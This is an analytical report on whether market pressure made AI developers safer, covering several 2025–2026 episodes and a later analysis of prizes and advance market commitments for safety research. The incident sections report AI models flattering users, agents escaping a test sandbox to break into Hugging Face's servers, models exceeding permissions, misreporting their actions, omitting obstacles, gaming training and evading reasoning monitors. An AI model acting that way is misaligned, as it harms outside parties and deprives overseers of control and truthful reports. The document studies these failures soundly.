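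Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) centres instead on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of them. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

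This reasoning could be sincere, but it also suited Anthropic's commercial interests. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. In a market growing that fast, a company that pauses for even a few months could lose many customers to rivals. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each consideration mattered.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The promise was therefore weaker from the start than many people had assumed, and it lasted about two and a half years.

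Anthropic still showed restraint after it gave up the promise. In April 2026 it withheld its Mythos model from public release because the model had found so many unknown security flaws in software, as Gertz and Kilcrease note. It also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to its prospectus. Yet thezvi writes that the prospectus makes clear Anthropic will not slow the pace of AI development on its own.

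Anthropic's customers do not appear to have cut their spending over the change to its pledge. The Indian Express reports that, as of September 2026, a group of customers that had spent $100 with the company a year earlier was spending about $900. Most of them were probably paying for more capable models, and some may never have heard of the pledge.

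## How customers and developers responded to safety failures

Anthropic's customers lost nothing on the day the company dropped its promise to pause, so their continued spending is weak evidence of how much they care about safety. Real failures are a better test, and four episodes between April 2025 and November 2026 show what customers and developers did before and after one. The order of events matters because a developer may change its practices after a failure for reasons unrelated to customers, or may have already planned the change.

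### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that the model praised almost any idea they gave it, including delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

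Users' feedback had helped to make ChatGPT more likely to flatter them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery.

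In a hypothetical example, the main training signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for a quarter as much as the main signal, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.925 to 0.825. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.5 to 1.3, and training will make the model flatter people even though nobody at the company wanted that.

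Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to launch the update. A small number of users had tried it and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users liked the update in the trial but complained about it within days of the launch. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, and one compliment is pleasant, so people probably noticed the pattern of flattery only after many answers, or when they saw what the model was telling everyone else. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

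Customers discovered the fault only by using the product. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update proactively, and its release notes gave too little information. The company acted quickly once people noticed. It monitored early use and feedback for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday. That was too soon for cancelled subscriptions to have caused the reversal, though the company may have feared them. It also faced criticism from AI experts and former executives, and several journalists had told Willison they wanted to write about the problem.

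Complaints from users then led OpenAI to give users' ratings less weight. It promised to let problems such as deception, hallucination and a bad personality block a launch, even when trials with users looked good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to explain the known limitations of each update.

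In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some found the new model colder, some had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and others had built their work around it. Within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. The protest is consistent with the experiments in which people preferred a more agreeable AI, but it doesn't prove that users wanted flattery, because they were not asking for the April update. Users persuaded OpenAI to reverse both the April update and the removal of GPT-4o, but only the first reversal clearly made ChatGPT safer.

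### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off to reveal the models' full ability. AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

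The agents were looking for ways to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's customers could not have noticed any of this. The break-in did not affect their data or the products they used, and those products had safeguards that the tested models lacked. The losses were suffered by Hugging Face and by a customer of another company, Modal, after the agents took over that customer's application. OpenAI's customers therefore had little reason to leave over losses of their own, but they did learn something about how carefully the company ran its tests.

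Details of the incident emerged slowly. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). It published its full report five weeks later, alongside a separate 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

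Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Much of what a buyer would want to know happened earlier. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity disabled an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI removed some weaknesses and resumed testing three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI disclosed these earlier events itself, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped it check key findings.

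After the break-in, OpenAI isolated the research model's weights, delayed some training runs, restricted internet access in its test environments and devoted more computing power to monitoring what models write as they reason. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards because of the break-in and, separately, because of the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company's policy on severe risks required stronger safeguards for a model as good at hacking as Astra. OpenAI would probably have done some of this work even without the break-in.

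### Looking for the customers who left

Companies that use AI agents became more careful, or at least talked more about being careful. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) describes companies restricting what agents can do, which systems they can reach and when a person has to step in. It cites a survey of 500 companies by the IT company Infosys and the research firm HfS Research, in which almost 60 per cent said their most advanced agents did only simple, rules-based tasks. Only 12 per cent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The survey report came out earlier in the year, so much of this caution probably began before July.

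Like companies' own checks on AI-written code, these restrictions do not reward safer developers. Customers could instead buy less powerful models. Das and Aryan report that Arun Ramchandran, who runs the software engineering company QBurst, thinks most companies should do this for now, for both cost and security reasons. Developers of the most advanced models would lose money if many customers followed his advice.

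There is no good public evidence that OpenAI's customers cancelled contracts, paused their use of its models or demanded new terms because of the break-in. This is only a weak reason to think that none did, because companies seldom announce that they have dropped a supplier. A customer that signed a one-year contract in June 2026 might also have no chance to leave until the following summer, and others may have wanted to leave but found it too expensive. A fair test would compare customers due to renew just before 21 July with those due to renew just after, but only OpenAI has the data.

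Reports of OpenAI's revenue are a rough substitute. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, and Axios reported in late September that its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The two figures may well measure different things, so the apparent rise of about 75 per cent in less than seven weeks is unreliable. Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, while annual recurring revenue usually counts only subscriptions and other continuing business. Companies also define both terms differently. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

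Anthropic's annualized revenue depends heavily on the period used to calculate it. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to thezvi. Annualized, the first figure is about $33 billion and the second about $67 billion.

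The reports on OpenAI make a mass departure of customers unlikely, but a smaller one could easily have gone unnoticed. If OpenAI had lost 5 per cent of its business because of the break-in, its revenue might have been $66.5 billion instead of $70 billion, and the press would still have reported spectacular growth. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in September, between the two reports, and a better model could have attracted more customers than the break-in drove away.

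### Engineers moved before the accidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator's test environment had been open to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

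At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The reassignment began in early April, so it was not a response to the accidents. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual jobs.

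Anthropic gives three reasons, which are that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, that the company was using more autonomous agents than its usual controls could handle, and that its infrastructure was growing quickly. The company does not mention a customer request. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year and spent three months on the work, the total would have been about $19 million, and postponing new features may have cost more.

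Customers may still have had some influence on the security push. Companies check security and privacy most often before buying AI, and Anthropic could have expected their questions. Among other things, the push reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. Anthropic admits that it overlooked the environments used for evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, and the July accidents happened there. Customers don't use those environments, so the gap is consistent with buyers' concerns having guided the work, although an ordinary oversight would have left the same gap.

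Other work that spring had even less to do with buyers. In February Anthropic threw away three days of training on an early version of Mythos because the model had begun to game its training. In April it stopped for about a month all changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments, including tasks a model could complete by cheating.

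The accidents also led Anthropic to pause outside tests of the hacking abilities of unreleased models, and to stop using its riskier training environments for several weeks. It built a system that detects a model's attempts to escape from a test and ends the task, and asked outside testers to follow a list of precautions. It also published an experiment on a possible cause. Researchers trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, then put it through simulated hacking tests. The model broke out and attacked other simulated systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree.

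Anthropic's growth slowed during the quarter in which it reported the accidents. Revenue rose by 45 per cent, compared with nearly 150 per cent in the previous quarter, as calculated from thezvi's figures and the total for the first half. But thezvi attributes the slowdown to unpopular models, competition from GPT-6 Astra, problems with data retention for the Fable model and perhaps the season, and does not mention the accidents. Thezvi also thinks Anthropic did badly compared with OpenAI, which had the best-known accident of the summer. If many customers had been choosing suppliers by their accident records, Anthropic would probably have done better than OpenAI.

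### A model that customers never received

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model had misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor and sometimes did more than it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, and had to weigh this against the risk that it would carry on without permission.

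No customer had used the model, but OpenAI could predict what customers would complain about. A travel agency, for example, would be furious with an agent that issued refunds without permission and then denied doing so. A developer worried about its customers would make the same decision about such a fault as one worried about losing control of its models.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra, since Anthropic launched a rival model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. But it also had political reasons to wait. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

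OpenAI had just had another accident. On 20 September, an agent in training, running on a different model, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Its monitoring had probably improved since July, when the agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to discover what they were doing.

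OpenAI had resumed training, with the models' internet access cut off, by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model has a fault related to one that had held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception" and, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Without comparable scores for GPT-6.1, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI had mostly fixed the problem or had become more willing to accept it.

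This time buyers could read about the fault before they paid, and about a restriction that many of them would not have wanted. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In one internal test it ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for the older model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore tightened the limits on what the model will help with. The company admits that this hinders some legitimate research and makes the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Customer demand does not easily explain this decision, because security researchers lose part of what they were paying for so that strangers are less likely to be attacked. Sales will not measure how much the researchers mind, because OpenAI cut the model's price by 20 per cent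 at the same time.

### Customers, courts, governments and staff

Customers had their clearest effect on the GPT-4o update, whose fault was visible to anyone and reached millions of people within days. In the later episodes, developers may have acted to avoid losing customers, but there is little direct evidence. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that failing to manage AI's safety risks could harm its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. However, companies selling shares to the public routinely list a wide range of risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that nearly a third of the document consists of such warnings.

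The prospectus also mentions lawsuits over harm caused by the company's models. Liability could matter most in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, because the victim can sue the developer without being a customer. The timing of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1, days before the Senate hearing, is consistent with fear of regulation. But fear of regulation doesn't explain why OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update only four days after the rollout started, and Anthropic doesn't give it as a reason for moving its engineers in April.

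Public pressure from staff mostly came too late to explain the changes made in July and August. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and on 9 September accused them of gambling with people's lives. His post received more than 164 million views. Many Anthropic employees had recently signed a letter calling for the industry to coordinate its pace. The post and the letter could have influenced what OpenAI did later in September, and staff may have been pressing for changes in private long before.

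Anthropic's own judgement best explains its work in the spring, which began before the accidents and meant giving up new features. But almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and had an interest in looking careful. As a public benefit corporation, it also has an unusual legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

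Customer complaints may also have influenced a later launch decision. In April 2025 OpenAI overruled its uneasy testers because users liked the GPT-4o update. After users complained about the chatbot's flattery, the company promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, and 17 months later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for behaviour that no customer had seen. The break-in at Hugging Face might have been enough to cause that decision by itself. But if the promise made the decision easier, the earlier complaints helped keep a much more capable model from reaching customers.

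## Paying for verified safety results

Customers complain only about the faults they notice. A government or charity that worries about other faults can promise money to whoever fixes them, which creates demand that ordinary buyers don't. But it then has to tell whether the result is really safe, which those buyers find very hard to do.

### What a prize has to pay

Suppose a safety project would cost a laboratory $40 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. If only one laboratory enters and the result has no other commercial value, the prize must be $200 million for the laboratory to break even on average. The funder would then pay an average of $40 million, the same as a grant would cost, but the prize shifts the four-in-five risk of losing that money from the funder to the laboratory.

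Most laboratories would want compensation for that risk. If this one insisted on an average profit of $20 million, the prize would have to be $300 million, and the funder would pay $60 million on average. A funder that knows which laboratory to back would do better to give it a grant.

A prize makes more sense when the funder cannot tell who has a good plan. Suppose three laboratories want the $40 million grant, only one has a workable plan, and each knows whether its own plan would work. A funder that chooses at random has a 1-in-15 chance of success, so it spends an average of $600 million per success. A $300 million prize attracts only the laboratory with the workable plan and costs $300 million per success.

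Competition between laboratories raises the prize needed to attract them. If two laboratories each have an independent one-in-five chance of success, each has an 18 per cent chance of winning the prize, so the break-even prize rises to about $222 million. There is a 36 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and the funder pays $80 million on average, the same as the cost of two grants.

### When cheating pays better than research

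Suppose someone can enter a product that only looks safe. The attempt costs $1 million and passes the test one time in ten. With a $200 million prize, its expected profit is $19 million, compared with zero for honest work. Ten independent attempts would cost $10 million and have a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once.

Raising the prize to $300 million would increase the expected profit from a single attempt at cheating to $29 million and from honest work to $20 million. With a $200 million prize, cheating would be unprofitable only if the test passed fewer than one false entry in 200.

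A deposit could also deter cheating. If every entrant had to deposit $22 million and got it back only if the entry passed, the average cheating attempt would lose $0.8 million. An honest laboratory whose project had failed would not enter, so it would not risk the deposit. But few university groups could raise $22 million, and a laboratory might not know whether its own model was safe.

Another defence is to write the test after entries close. The K Prize, a contest for AI systems that write software, offers $1 million to the first open-source system to score above 90 per cent. Its first round, which had 616 teams, closed before the organisers began collecting the test set (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). Entrants therefore cannot train on the questions. A model could still recognise that it was being tested and behave well for that reason.

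### How the vaccine commitment worked

An advance market commitment, unlike a prize, pays for a product as people use it. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect countries that cannot pay much.

Besides poverty, the timing of price negotiations discouraged investment in vaccines. A company has to pay for research and a factory before it negotiates a price, and by then the buyer can push the price down towards the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and it also explains why the developer in Tsoy's model does too little safety training. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) was the first formal analysis of how a promise made before the investment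 could solve the problem.

Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Gavi, an international alliance that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, launched the programme in 2009. Gavi's *How it works* describes the terms:

1. An independent committee checked whether a vaccine met a published standard.
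2. The manufacturer committed itself to supplying a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each.
3. In return, it got a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the 200 million doses needed each year.
4. It received this money as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of its doses.

According to Gavi, the World Health Organization wrote the standard, which covered effectiveness, safety, dosing and packaging. A company that promised 50 million doses a year was entitled to $375 million.

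The fund tied each supplier's share of the money to the capacity it promised. A promise of 30 million doses a year earned $225 million, and a promise of 60 million earned $450 million. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance Market Commitments* that this gives companies a reason to build larger factories. If the fund had instead added $3.50 to every dose until it ran out, it would have covered about 429 million doses. A sole supplier making 30 million doses a year would have collected the whole $1.5 billion in about 14 years, and doubling its output would only have brought the money sooner.

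In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, and both later increased their commitments. By 2016, annual supply exceeded 160 million doses and the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues report that the programme immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. In 2020 the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply a new vaccine at $2 a dose, 43 per cent below the original price, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020).

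### How much the commitment changed

Few people doubt that the pneumococcal vaccine saved lives, but many of the children it saved might have received it without the donors' commitment. One pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and others covering the strains common in poorer countries were already in late-stage trials when donors made the commitment.

Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the programme, admit that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi supported over a similar period without such a commitment. In Gavi's countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. They calculate that at the slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. However, the two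 vaccines may have spread at different rates for other reasons. They also argue that the pneumococcal vaccine was such good value that even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the programme.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is much more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) argues that high prices, not a lack of research, had kept the existing vaccine from poorer countries. Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the fund but fell short of demand by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

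The two sides also disagree about price. MSF thinks better information about manufacturers' costs might have led to a lower one. Kremer and colleagues reply that losing a vaccine does far more harm than overpaying for it. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried at least a 4 per cent risk that the companies would refuse. But they concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both kept supplying the vaccine at $2.90.

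Gavi's final evaluation supports parts of both accounts. The evaluators interviewed 71 experts and compared the programme's vaccine with three others. According to Gavi, they found no evidence that the programme had sped up research on new products, but concluded that it had increased supply by making manufacturers more confident of demand. It also encouraged manufacturers to develop multi-dose vials, which cut costs. Uptake rose faster, although the evaluators thought demand might have been high without the programme.

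Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, likewise found that advance market commitments had a limited effect on research and a clearer one on deployment. They also examined Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government ordered $29.2 billion of Covid-19 vaccines, some before regulators had approved them. Those orders probably sped up research, but demand was enormous anyway, and the companies could draw on decades of publicly funded science.

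The pneumococcal programme is therefore better evidence about expanding the supply of a nearly finished product than about inventing one. A promise to buy security hardware that already works as a prototype would resemble the programme, but a reward for solving alignment would be closer to the malaria vaccine that Kremer and Glennerster had in mind. That case is much harder, and the programme did not test it.

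Kremer and colleagues suggest making users pay part of the price as a safeguard in harder cases. A country will not help pay for a vaccine that meets the specification but doesn't suit its clinics. Similarly, a travel agency might refuse to pay its share of an AI safety tool that made its chatbot too slow. But the agency couldn't tell whether the tool detected hidden misbehaviour, so its willingness to pay wouldn't show that the tool did.

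### Proposals for AI

The Market Shaping Accelerator has designed $10 billion to $12 billion of pull funding, but its list, which the Center for Global Development (CGD) published in August 2026, includes nothing for AI safety. CGD says advance market commitments are rare because they are expensive, they take time to design and too few institutions can run them. Ideas for using pull funding in AI safety include a government programme and prizes from private donors.

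| Proposal | Target | Test | Payer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZEW's milestones | Safer generative AI, such as a model that makes fewer false statements | Simulated attacks, plus public comparisons of usefulness | The EU | Not fixed; a survey of developers would guide it |
| Large rewards for a list of outcomes | Outcomes chosen by experts, such as a lower risk of weight theft | Varies; forecasters might estimate the fall in risk | The OpenAI Foundation | Billions of dollars in total |
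| Delaney's prizes | Mainly hardware for verifying how data centres use their chips | A technical specification, a benchmark or a panel | New donors from the AI industry | Not fixed; perhaps billions for solving alignment |

In a paper from the German economic research institute ZEW, *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) propose that the EU pay the first developer to reach each of a series of safety milestones. They hope the payments will lead developers to find methods that improve safety as predictably as more data and computing power have improved capability.

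A model that refuses every request would be safe but useless, so developers would also have to show that their models worked well. Rehse and colleagues suggest measuring performance with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between anonymous models. Since people sometimes prefer flattery, a developer could win votes by making its model less truthful. To measure safety, Rehse and colleagues would have many different people try to make the model misbehave, which should be harder to game than a fixed list of forbidden words.

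They also suggest that the EU could set the reward by asking a sample of developers to name the smallest reward they would compete for and the most they would pay for AI chips. The EU would then offer each developer chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. Developers with expensive plans probably value chips more, so a developer that exaggerated the reward it needed would be offered chips at a higher price.

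The penalty might be too small. If exaggerating raises the reward by $50 million and the developer has a one-in-five chance of winning, the exaggeration is worth $10 million on average, so it is profitable unless the chip deal costs the developer more than that. Developers might also collude, as Rehse and colleagues acknowledge. When in doubt, the researchers would set rewards high, which is sensible if the test is good but attracts cheats if it isn't.

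A more ambitious scheme, proposed online in 2026, would have the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, commit billions of dollars to pay for verified results. Experts would first spend a few million dollars choosing outcomes, valuing them and writing the rules. Investors could back contestants in return for equity, so a team would not need $40 million of its own. One possible target is a cheap security measure that cuts the risk of model weights being stolen by a set percentage, as judged by independent forecasters. Relying on forecasts would spare the funder from waiting for thefts to occur, but contestants could profit by persuading the forecasters that a measure worked when it did not.

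Delaney favours prizes when nobody can predict the winner, when judges can easily verify a solution and when publicity would help. Hardware fits these conditions best. For example, donors could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data centre run models but not train new ones. Delaney doubts that anyone could write a detailed specification for solving alignment, so a grand prize would instead need a varied panel of researchers to agree, with great confidence, that somebody had solved it.

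Contestants have to trust the judging panel. XPRIZE, which runs large public contests, once withheld a grand prize after several teams had met the published criteria but failed a more subjective judgement. Contestants were furious. A funder that did the same in AI safety might struggle to attract entrants to its next contest.

A comment on Delaney's post describes a way to postpone the judgement. A jury would award $10 million for the work from an earlier year that had done most to make things go well. Ten juries, one a year for ten years, would judge each year's work, so covering ten years of work would cost $1 billion. A result that looked impressive at first but later proved worthless would stop winning money. But few laboratories could finance a project on such uncertain income.

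Delaney also argues that donors whose investments are growing fast should prefer to pay later. Another comment points out that this works only if the donor's money grows faster than the contestant's. If both can double their money in a year, a contestant values a $2 million prize next year no more than $1 million now.

### What past contests bought

AI safety researchers have run several contests, but with much smaller rewards than these proposals envisage.

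| Contest | What it asked for | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round, 2017 | Alignment research | More than 40 | $15,000, shared by six winners |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2022 | Ways to make a model report honestly what it knows | 197 | $274,000, in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | Important tasks that larger models do worse than smaller ones | More than 80 | 11 third prizes, no grand prize |

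Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *AI alignment prize winners and next round*, said the first contest had attracted far more good work than they had hoped for, and they tripled the planned $5,000 in prize money. A later round drew about 30 fewer entries. One participant suggested that the polish of the winning entries had discouraged newcomers, and another thought the novelty had worn off.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to answer simple questions honestly whenever it knows the answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that for every method ARC's researchers had thought of, they could describe a case in which the trained model would know better and still give a bad answer. A single counterexample can show that a method is not fully reliable, but failing to find one does not prove that the method works.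 ARC therefore paid for useful ideas, and reports awarding prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and $1,000 for each honourable mention. The entries included some new tricks and counterexamples, but most explored approaches ARC had already considered.

Entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize were easier to test, because the organisers could give the same task to models of different sizes and compare the scores. They still had to judge which tasks mattered. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* explains that no entry revealed a problem robust and major enough to deserve the grand prize.

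The contest produced 11 datasets and a paper, *Inverse Scaling*, which identified four possible causes of the effect, such as a tendency to repeat memorised text rather than follow instructions. At least one winning result did not last. A comment on *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 reversed the trend on the "hindsight neglect" task. Judges can therefore pay for a correctly verified result that no longer holds for the next model.

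These contests show that modest sums can attract ideas from many people, some of whom might have worked on the problem anyway. The first two together paid out $289,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the $40 million project. The contests don't show whether laboratories would risk spending $40 million to compete for a larger prize.

### What a judge can verify

The security of model weights is among the easier results to test. A funder could hire attackers to try to steal a dummy file from a developer's servers within three months and pay them a bonus if they succeed. The outcome is easy to judge because the attackers either get the file or don't. If they fail, the funder learns that the defences withstood an attack of known strength, though a better-funded attacker or a dishonest employee might still succeed. Publishing a full account of the successful defence, however, could help thieves.

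A funder would also have to ask for more protection than developers already want, because a prize for ordinary precautions would mostly pay them for things they would do anyway.

Nobody has a reliable test for whether a model has hidden aims. A $200 million prize for a model that shows no sign of such aims in an evaluation would reward a developer for removing the signs, even if the model still had the aims.

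| Result | Possible test | What a pass would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are hard to steal | Hired attackers with a fixed budget | Whether stronger attackers or insiders would succeed |
| Hardware that cannot train models | Engineers try to train a model on it | Whether owners could later modify it |
| A monitor that catches a misbehaving model | Researchers make a strong model misbehave and count how often a weaker one catches it | Whether other models would misbehave in the same way |
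| A method for finding hidden aims | Researchers plant aims in some models, and entrants identify which | Whether the method finds aims that nobody planted |
| A model with no hidden aims | No reliable test | Whether the model is only pretending |

Contests with planted aims could help develop better tests. Delaney describes a $50,000 contest in which entrants had to find the hidden trigger that the organisers had built into a model. Such a contest can also make guessing unprofitable with as few as eight models. If each model has an even chance of containing a planted aim, a guesser has a 1-in-256 chance of classifying all eight correctly. That is below the 1-in-200 limit in the earlier example, so guessing would lose money even with a $200 million prize. But an entrant could still win with a method that only detects traces of the planting process, and that method would miss an aim that arose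 in ordinary training.

### Where grants work better

Grants suit research when nobody can specify the useful result in advance. In 2017, when researchers were testing learning from human feedback on simulated robots, a funder could not easily have described the method's commercial uses. A prize for better robot control might not have rewarded what later made the method valuable.

Researchers also need money before they have results. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, finds that advance market commitments work best when the basic research is done, the milestones are clear and several companies can compete. Its paper *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development* suggests them for fields that can plan five to seven years ahead. Much alignment research meets none of these conditions.

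Prizes discourage sharing, too. Suppose one laboratory spends $10 million and finds that an approach doesn't work. If it is competing for a prize, it has no reason to warn three rivals that are about to spend $10 million each on the same approach. A grant can require the laboratory to publish the failure, which might save its rivals $30 million. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners publish their findings.

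Someone also has to build the test before a prize can depend on it. A grant can pay for that work. Independent assessors paid from a pooled fund could later run the test, so that no contestant pays its own assessor.

Grants and prizes can also support the same project. The Serum Institute received substantial grants for its vaccine, and the advance market commitment then gave it a market. Nagar and colleagues recommend combining the two. In the example of the $40 million project, a $20 million grant would cut the break-even prize from $200 million to $100 million. The funder's average cost would stay at $40 million, but the expected profit from a $1 million attempt to cheat would fall from $19 million to $9 million. However, the funder would have to choose which laboratory got the grant, which it would not have to do with a prize alone.
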